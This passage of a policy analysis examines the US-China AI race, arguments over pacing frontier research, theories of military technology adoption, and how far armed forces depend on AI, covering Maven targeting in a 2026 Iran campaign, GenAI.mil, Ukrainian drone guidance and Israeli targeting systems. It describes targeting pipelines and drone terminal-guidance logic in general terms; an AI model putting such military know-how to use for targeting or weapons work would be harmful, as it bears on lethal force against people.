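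Amodei takes a harder line on chips than Trump. The president has kept controls on the most advanced chips but is open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His administration has also held back from tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctioning Chinese companies that distill American models. One reason for caution is that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. Stricter controls might therefore widen the American lead in AI but leave the armed forces short of weapons.

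### Why Beijing and others see containment

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" the day after it appeared, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*. The newspaper objected that his proposals would have the United States first cut China off from chips to widen the gap, and only then offer to negotiate a joint slowdown. It also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, which would defeat the purpose of pacing.

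The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic wrote in May of a chance to "lock in" a 12-to-24-month lead. China would then have to accept a long period of inferiority in a technology that Anthropic expects to shape the military balance. Anthropic replies, in effect, that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give Washington more to bargain with, but it would also give Beijing a stronger reason to catch up before agreeing to anything.

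The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In the situation Amodei assumes, the leader slows down and the follower sprints to overtake. In the model, the remedy is to make the follower more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting its supply of chips does not do. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger" and suggests talking about the vulnerabilities both sides share.

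Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when industry, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. This question is difficult for anyone who fears both a loss of control and a Chinese victory, because Amodei's plan protects against a Chinese victory only if developers solve the problem of control.

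### The companies' commercial interests

Anthropic would profit from some of what it proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, has been profitable for two consecutive quarters and is preparing to go public. The New Indian Express puts the expected value of the listing at more than two trillion dollars. A limit that held every company to the same pace would tend to keep the leading company ahead.

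Export controls and action against distillation would also protect American companies from cheaper competition. According to data Kumari cites from the measurement company Larridin, certain Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks the company tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. Amodei himself presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

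None of this proves him wrong. Anthropic gave something up when it postponed its next training run, because its rivals had made no matching promise. A wish to preserve the present order does not explain why Musk supported the plan, since his company is not one of the two leaders. Companies also have an interest in speed, and Abiri describes how they have used China to argue for it. In March 2025, while officials were drafting national AI policy, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." Companies have had something to gain from arguing for both restraint and speed, so their support is weak evidence for either. Embedded evaluators would give outsiders better evidence, as long as the companies did not choose or control them.

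### What they concede, and what they want from the military

Amodei accepts most of the case for accelerating. He agrees that AI will affect the balance of power, that the American lead is short and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He also doubts that China would agree to a broad slowdown. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new ability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination in "weeks, not years", which would make a short lead more valuable than most critics of the race think. But Amodei disagrees with Hegseth about what to do with the lead, because he would use some of it to make models safer.

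People who want a joint agreement concede less. Abiri grants that AI poses real security problems but denies that any lead will last. The July letter and the Korea Times article accept that the United States needs other countries to take part. Sanders's bill doesn't depend on Chinese participation, so it concedes the least to the accelerationists and is the most vulnerable to their argument.

The two groups also want different things from the armed forces. Supporters of an agreement look for military uses of AI that the United States and China could both give up, starting with control over nuclear weapons. The Korea Times would add crisis escalation to the agenda for talks between the two countries.

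Amodei wants democracies to use AI for their defence, and in the favourable 2028 scenario their cyber specialists use it widely. The limits he proposes in *The Adolescence of Technology* depend less on what China does. He would allow democracies every defensive use except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a country's own citizens. He sees legitimate uses for fully autonomous weapons but wants strict safeguards against their abuse.

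## The case that adoption matters more than having the best model

Both Hegseth, who wants to protect the American lead in frontier models, and Amodei, who wants to give up some of it for safety, assume that the lead is a major source of military power. Several scholars of technology and war think they are mostly wrong, because an armed force gains power from a technology by using it widely and well. That takes trained people, new procedures and a willingness to reorganise, and a country can have the best model in the world without any of them.

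Their evidence is mainly historical. The countries that gained most from a new military technology were often not the ones that invented it.

### The aircraft carrier and adoption capacity

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it treated the carrier as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and this use transformed naval warfare.

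Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, explains such cases with what he calls adoption-capacity theory. He argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that to benefit from a military innovation, a country needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how its force recruits, trains and operates. The technology is easier to afford when civilian customers share the cost of developing it. Change is hardest when it threatens what the force sees as its main task, or the status of the officers who run it.

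Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most countries decided not to compete and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but they require little reorganisation, and even a crude bomb makes its owner powerful. The book's theory therefore implies that adoption matters most when an innovation forces an organisation to change, not that it always matters more than possession. How much adoption matters for AI depends largely on whether AI requires extensive reorganisation, as carriers do, or little, as nuclear weapons do.

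Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, technologies with many uses, some much easier to adopt than others. Project Maven was easy to adopt because software that sorts drone footage does not threaten any high-status job. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, was harder, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the military's failure to fund it. Swarms of cheap aircraft, or software that coordinates a whole battle, would require new specialisms and new routes to promotion in services that pilots of crewed aircraft have long dominated. These uses may change war the most, and a better model would not remove the organizational obstacles to adopting them.

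A frontier model is not the right tool for some tasks. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz says that a chatbot trained on the internet will not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch sooner. Earlier detection requires specialised data, which an armed force has to collect or simulate for itself.

Horowitz's theory allows that a lead in AI could last. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, he expects it to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. But if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, early adopters could keep their advantage. The cost of training a frontier model now favours the United States, though a rival that steals or distills one avoids much of that cost.

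### Electricity and the long wait

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists then at Oxford, take the comparison with electricity further. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers most of its benefits only after other technologies change to fit it. They argue that such a technology affects military power through many small improvements, which take decades to add up.

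The electrification of factories shows why adoption takes so long. Industrial dynamos, which generate electric current, appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the plant.

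Navies were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a full part of its operations. Senior officers, who had been masters of their own ships, saw radio as a threat to their authority. People also could not tell in advance which uses of radio would matter. Magazines predicted electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented or built more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

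Electricity also increased military power indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end. AI could have a similar effect if it improves the factories that build ordinary weapons.

Ding and Dafoe think a country needs a strong civilian industry to benefit militarily from a technology like electricity, and they test the idea by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russians were the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and they made good electric mines. But they had no leading electrical companies, relied on imported parts and were short of skilled workers. When they fought the Germans at Tannenberg in 1914, one of their two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Russians also lacked the knowledge to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their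 marching orders in detail and took 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was generally poorer than Britain, and that alone could explain the difference. Ding and Dafoe therefore also look at submarines, a technology with few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign ones, which suggests that its weakness in electricity was not just due to poverty or bad organisation. The comparison is sensible but weak evidence, because a poor country might find it easier to build 18 good submarines than to equip an enormous army with radios, regardless of how many other uses each technology has.

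Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces need a large supply of ordinary AI engineers more than they need star researchers or cutting-edge models, because these engineers adapt general models to particular jobs. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. The use of Maven in Iran does not refute this, since the French used searchlights against the Prussians in 1870, decades before electricity transformed war. But if every early success counts as only a first application, it is hard to see what could disprove the theory before the 2050s.

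Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about whether followers catch up. They argue that an army does not adopt AI by copying a model, just as it does not electrify by buying one dynamo. On this view, China could copy every American model and still fall behind if it had too few people able to use them. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding thinks the United States has the advantage here because more of its universities and other training institutions meet a basic standard of quality. He would rather train more engineers than restrict China's access to technology.

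Others think China is ahead at spreading AI. Graylin, a technology executive who worked with China for 35 years, points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and that its companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. He may be right about the civilian economy, but his figures are weak evidence of how well the Chinese armed forces use AI. If Ding and Dafoe are right, though, a strong civilian base should eventually help those forces.

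### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the national security law site Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea of an AI race. The space race had an obvious end, when someone stood on the Moon, but they see no such end in AI because each advance leads to another. They think a country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. They argue that officials should tell the public if they have that in mind.

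Arbel and Tokson think that speeding up AI development often helps rivals keep up, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation on a problem before it answers. The company kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades. Those technologies depend on factories and on manufacturing experience that rivals cannot get from reading a research paper or using the product.

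Their main complaint is that officials treat a marginal benefit as an absolute one. They agree that an American lead is worth having. But when a government regulates medicines or cars, it weighs what a rule costs against what it prevents, and the cost to national industry is only one consideration. If a safety test delayed each new model by two weeks, an official would normally ask how much harm the test prevents and how much two weeks of lead are worth. An official who believes America must win the race no matter what has no reason to ask either question. They object to Hegseth's "speed wins," among other statements.

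Arbel and Tokson show that a lead in AI is unlikely to last forever, but a temporary lead can still be valuable. Electricity gave no country a permanent lead either, yet Russia lost an army at Tannenberg partly because it was behind in electrical technology. Russia lacked equipment and skilled people, though, so the example supports the case for adoption more than the case for invention.

### Slowing research while speeding up use

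If adoption matters most, a state could slow frontier research and still strengthen its armed forces. For example, country A's best models might appear six months before equally good ones from country B. If A's army takes 18 months to put a new model to work and B's takes six, B's army will have equally good models six months before A's does. If A then slows its research until its lead falls to three months, but also cuts its army's delay to six months, its army will be three months ahead. This example compares only when each army gets its models. Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe would care even more about how well each army had learned to use them.

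Some ways of slowing AI development could make adoption easier. An army needs large amounts of compute to keep AI systems running and to turn a general model into a tool for logistics or target recognition, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. A cap on research compute would leave more for that work. If new models came out less often, testers would have more time with each one, and what soldiers learned about its faults would stay useful for longer.

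Releasing a better model does not remove the obstacles to adopting AI in the armed forces. Kane and Chaudhry argue that without new policies, trained staff and infrastructure, AI will stay in a handful of early-adopter offices, and they note that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly describes the American problem as institutional rather than technological.

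Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe do not use their theories to argue for a slowdown, and Ding advises the United States to concentrate on "running fast". Arbel and Tokson, however, list measured pacing of frontier research among the options that become possible once policymakers stop thinking in terms of a race. If adoption matters more than having the best model, slowing development would do less military harm, but the reason to slow would still have to come from concerns about safety. One argument for tighter chip controls would also be weaker, because a bigger lead in models would add less to American military power than Anthropic supposes.

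A badly designed slowdown could still hurt adoption. Ding and Dafoe argue that the armed forces draw their skills from civilian industry. A pause that drove investors and engineers out of AI would therefore weaken the military as well as AI companies. A limit on research would do less damage if it let companies keep selling and improving their products.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

The best reply to this argument is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, a frontier model can write software that connects it to a military database, help staff plan an operation and draft its own user manual. If better models do more of this work, slowing frontier research would also slow adoption.

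Both theories allow for this objection. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge evidence that general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than they once did. Horowitz's 2018 article covers only narrow AI (systems built for one task) because he expected it to matter most to armed forces over the next two decades, but general-purpose models were helping to plan strikes within eight years.

Cyber operations are the clearest case for having the best model. Aaron Estes, an executive at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster. That makes sense for summarising reports, where a slightly better model rarely matters. But when two sides are competing to find flaws in a network, whether a model is good enough depends on what the opponent's model can find. A small team of specialists can also use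 such a model without retraining a whole army. In Horowitz's terms, the model is therefore more like the nuclear bomb than the aircraft carrier, because it is expensive to develop but easy for an organisation to absorb.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, goes further and argues that military predominance now comes from having the best models. He concedes that access to them is necessary but not sufficient, because the armed forces must also integrate them. But if access is necessary, good training and organisation can make up for an inferior model only up to a point.

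Automated research could make the initial lead even more important, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI systems would give anyone a lasting advantage, since returns usually diminish and every developer needs chips and electricity. If progress gradually levels off, a follower six months behind ends up with almost the same abilities as the leader, whereas if ability keeps doubling every few months, the same delay produces an ever larger gap. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligent AI could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they think it would be reckless to deploy it before anyone knows how to control it.

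Even very capable AI would leave some of the old delays in place. It took a world war, several acts of Congress and orders from the president to overcome American naval officers' resistance to radio. People also need time to learn when to trust a machine. In the Texas National Security Review podcast, Horowitz explains that he and his co-author Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it. People who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. An army that replaces its models every few months might keep many of its staff knowing just enough to be overconfident.

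## How far armed forces already depend on AI

An armed force depends on an AI system to the extent that it would do its work worse without the system. It can use a system heavily without depending on it much. If the Pentagon switched off all its AI tomorrow, a clerk who drafts award citations with a chatbot would go back to typing them, with little effect on the Army. But a targeting cell of 20 people that uses AI to do the work of 2,000 would fall behind within hours, because the other 1,980 people it would need are not available. Usage statistics count both uses in the same way.

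How heavily an armed force relies on AI depends on what its people would use instead. Dependence grows as the force cuts staff or stops teaching older methods, even if the software stays the same. A slowdown in frontier research would leave every current model running, so heavy dependence on today's systems would not prove that armed forces urgently need the next ones.

### From sensor to strike in Maven

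American targeting follows much the same sequence with or without AI. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes that sequence, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A weaponeer matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write the orders for each unit.

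The Maven Smart System speeds up parts of this sequence. A sensor reading becomes a strike roughly as follows:

1. Maven puts feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications on one map. Analysts used to consult separate systems with incompatible formats, and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it, CSIS reports.
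2. Vision models search the imagery for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each likely match. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. The software checks the detection against military databases and open sources, and staff decide whether to propose it as a target.
4. An algorithm ranks the weapons that could reach the target. The same map displays friendly forces and civilians in the area.
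5. An officer approves the strike and orders it from the same screen. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One.
6. Drones or satellites watch the result. Maven can then go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes it.

Accounts differ on the language model's role in these steps. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before large language models existed. According to Joshi, Claude helps the other components work together but does not recommend targets itself. Klare describes a larger role, writing that since the Pentagon merged Claude with Maven in late 2024, commanders have been able to generate lists of radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. Losing the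 language model would make Maven clumsier to use if Defense One is right, and would also leave staff less able to set priorities quickly if Klare is right.

The Pentagon plans to rely on Maven for years. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The fiscal 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform.

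### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. The White House's count, which Klare reports, includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base.

Use of Maven rose steeply during the campaign. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next and unclassified use by 38%. At one point users used about 20 billion tokens in a day (tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write). The daily peak rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level.

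A person who writes code with AI all day may use a quarter of a million tokens, so 20 billion tokens is what 80,000 such people would use in a day. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly that many users, and few of them are likely to be programmers. AI agents may explain much of the volume, since an agent can work through thousands of pages without anyone typing a question.

These numbers, like the user counts for GenAI.mil, do not measure what the armed forces gained. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what its users had produced during the war.

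The figures are better evidence of demand for computing power. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said of this growth that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A chip shortage could therefore hold back military AI even if no company slowed its research.

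### How much of the tempo came from AI

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain the baseline. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. American forces carried out that assault without Maven. If Cooper is roughly right, they could already hit about half as many targets 23 years earlier, so AI cannot have increased the number they can hit tenfold.

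The two claims are easier to reconcile if AI mainly saves staff. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the 2003 war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is the best evidence that an American force depends on AI, though it probably overstates the saving. Soldiers on exercise do not face an enemy who hides and shoots back, and the 20 people presumably relied on engineers and intelligence staff elsewhere. But even if the true saving were a tenth as large, a headquarters that lost Maven would need 200 people where it now has 20.

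The timing of the strikes suggests that earlier planning mattered a great deal. Bloomberg reported on 5 March, the sixth day of the campaign, that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets. If that figure was up to date, they hit about as many targets on the first day as in the five days after it. Over all 38 days they averaged about 340 a day. A stock of targets that planners had prepared before the war, with aircraft and missiles already in position, better explains why the first day was so much busier. Maven does not explain it, because staff had the software throughout and used it more and more.

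Many of those targets would have been easy to prepare for because factories and fixed air defence sites do not move. Intelligence staff can find them and weaponeers can choose munitions for them months in advance. AI can contribute more when a target, such as a mobile missile launcher, appears after the fighting starts. The White House's categories do not separate fixed targets from mobile ones, so it is impossible to tell how many strikes needed fast targeting.

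Software cannot make up for a shortage of missiles either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* concludes that operations in 2026 exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". The bill includes $47.2 billion to speed up munitions purchases and production. If stocks limited those operations, better AI could have helped commanders choose targets but could not have let them strike many more.

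Even sympathetic observers are unsure whether AI made this pace possible. RUSI describes the pace as "seemingly enabled" by AI, though it also says humans alone could not have achieved the first day's pace. It adds that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. The amount of oversight matters for explaining the speed as well as for judging the ethics, because a staff can also speed up by checking less, and some of the time AI appears to have saved could have come from reduced verification.

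Comparing days when Maven worked with days when it did not would be better evidence than any of these figures, but the Pentagon has not published such a comparison and may not have measured the effect at all. CSIS notes that Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for the wider command network to which Maven belongs, or tracked progress towards them. My best reading of the public evidence is that planning, aircraft and munitions deserve most of the credit for the first day, and that AI deserves more of the credit for sustaining hundreds of strikes a day with a small staff. The frontier model contributed only part of AI's share, and the Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude from its systems is more direct evidence of how large that part is.

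### Staff work and GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, has far more users than Maven. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by July 2026 it had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 custom agents. In September, Stanley said that two million people had used it in one week.

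Much of what users do with GenAI.mil is office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users who liked it for memos, PowerPoint slides and award packages. Some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier" and compared it to ordinary commercial products. If GenAI.mil disappeared, these users would lose time but could still do this work. They might also return to one of the Pentagon's older chatbots, such as NIPRGPT or CamoGPT.

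Losing a single supplier would matter even less. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that the platform now offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini. A user whose preferred model went offline could switch to another the same day, although custom agents might need adjusting.

Some tasks have changed more. According to MeriTalk, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another agent cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's products, and he did not say how good the results were or how often units run these processes. Still, a cyber unit that plans its week around a 15-hour task would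 struggle if the task took 100 hours again.

NSA officials' comments about Mythos also suggest that dependence on recent models is greatest in cyber work. It is lowest in logistics. RUSI notes that the Defense Logistics Agency has 55 AI models at various stages of deployment. Much of this kind of software predicts when equipment will need repair or where supplies should go. A force that lost it could go back to fixed maintenance schedules, which waste parts and time but which mechanics already know.

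### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to depend on AI much more than it does now, especially for uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it in place by 1 October 2027. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times) suggests that the military has created only one other command of this kind since 2019, if the revived Space Command counts as new.

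Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly. It will test them in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to Military Times. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that the services will create new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare, and that each will set up its own component of the command. Career paths affect dependence because they determine which skills a force keeps. A service that trains drone specialists in place of pilots will eventually have fewer pilots to fall back on.

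Congress has not yet authorised the command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill that would permit a similar one, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The House passed its own bill in July, but the full Senate has not taken up the committee's version since a procedural vote failed that month. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the command among the differences negotiators still had to resolve. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and a Democratic majority starts again.

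Funding is also uncertain. The administration sought $53.6 billion to expand drone production through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. That was part of a $350 billion defence package, but the House budget resolution allows only $60 billion for the whole package, and the Senate has not adopted a resolution. Senate appropriators have offered an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) warns of the same difficulty. For now, the command shows what the Pentagon wants, but American forces do not yet have it and so cannot depend on it.

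### Drone guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Hegseth cited Ukraine as his model, and drones have transformed the war there. They cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Korea Times. But most of these drones have a human pilot, so the figure measures dependence on drones and is almost no evidence of dependence on AI.

A typical small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Jamming drowns out the signal, and even without jamming, the link often fails in the last few hundred metres as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Without guidance software, a drone that loses its link can't be steered and usually misses.

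With guidance software, the pilot marks a target while the link to the drone still works. The drone's processor stores what the marked object looks like and searches for the closest match in each new video frame. If the match appears to the left of centre, the drone turns left until the match is centred again. The processor, a cheap chip, repeats this many times a second without contact with the pilot. The guidance can fail if smoke hides the target or if the software switches to a similar object nearby.

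Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of fewer than two drones per hit, down from between six and seven. These estimates come from the field, not a controlled trial, and pilots may save the better drones for easier shots. Even a much smaller improvement would be valuable to an army short of trained pilots.

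Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones its industry made that year. The share has probably grown since, because the AI hardware is cheap and jamming has become more common.

Russia is working on similar systems. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but it can also examine the wreckage of the drones.

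Both armies also avoid jamming by steering each drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, but it limits the drone's range and can snag. Without guidance software, the two sides would use more cable and lose more drones for each hit, but the drone war would continue.

### China's plans and purchases

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of Epic Fury from which to judge how well their AI works. They rely mostly on official doctrine and purchasing records instead.

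The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe an ambitious plan for "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI throughout command, intelligence and weapons. One central concept calls for using big data and AI to find weak points in the American military's networks, then striking them with forces from several services at once. This closely resembles what the United States wants from Maven. However, the equipment needed to carry out this doctrine may be years away, and the Pentagon has some incentive to take Chinese plans at face value when it asks Congress for money.

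Purchasing records give more direct evidence of real systems. *Harnessed Lightning*, a Georgetown University study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), including purchases of autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software for predicting repairs. It estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Civilian companies and universities won many of them alongside state-owned arms makers.

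These records show broad and serious buying, but not whether the products worked or how many units received them. They also leave out secret contracts, which probably cover some of the most important systems. China has paraded uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines in Beijing, so the machines exist, but it is unknown how much they can do without an operator.

The PLA is also interested in language models. Reuters reported in 2025 that several PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so the PLA can run them on its own networks and keep using them whatever American companies do. No public evidence suggests that Chinese commanders would struggle without these models today.

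### Israel

Israel has used AI in war for longer and more intensively than China. Its former military chief, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the armed forces once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had since produced 100 in a day. If he is right, Israel depends on the software to keep finding targets in a long campaign, because analysts working without it would soon run out of targets.

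Israel has also used AI to identify people. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) cites Israeli intelligence officers who said a system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check information. The officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous. Both Lavender and the system Kochavi described predate the common use of language models in military work, which again suggests that an armed force can become dependent on AI without depending on frontier models.

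### Dependence by function

The last column below rates the evidence that forces depend on the AI, which is often weaker than the evidence that they use it.

| Function | AI used | Kind of model | Available fallback | Evidence of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in imagery | Maven's detection tools | Specialised vision models | Analysts, who can review only a fraction of the images | Fairly strong: the volume of imagery far exceeds what staff can view |
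| Matching weapons to targets | Maven's ranking tools | Data integration and ranking algorithms | Much larger staffs using separate systems | Moderate: staffing results from exercises |
| Summarising intelligence and drafting options | Claude in Maven | Frontier language model | Staff officers, or another company's model | Weak: officials' estimates and conflicting accounts of its role |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | Frontier language models | Several interchangeable models, older chatbots or typing | Weak, despite very wide use |
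| Finding flaws in networks | Mythos and custom agents | Frontier models | Human specialists and older models | Moderate: consistent claims, but all from officials |
| Maintenance and supply | Prediction software | Mostly specialised models | Fixed schedules | Weak: counts of projects, not of results |
| Hitting targets despite jamming | Drone guidance in Ukraine and Russia | Small vision models | Fibre-optic cable, or more drones per target | Moderate: large estimated gains, but no controlled trials |
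| Producing target lists in Gaza | Israeli targeting systems | Specialised data-analysis models | Analysts, at a far slower rate | Moderate: a former commander's figures and disputed testimony |
| Chinese command and intelligence | Systems named in PLA contracts | Specialised and open-weight models | Existing staff and procedures | Very weak: purchases and doctrine, with no combat record |

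## What happened when the Pentagon tried to remove Claude

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered the armed forces to stop using Claude within six months. Claude was then the only frontier model cleared for their most secret networks. The order is the nearest thing to a test of how much a military depends on one frontier model.

### Two limits on Claude's use

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved.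 In January the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", WFMD reports, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

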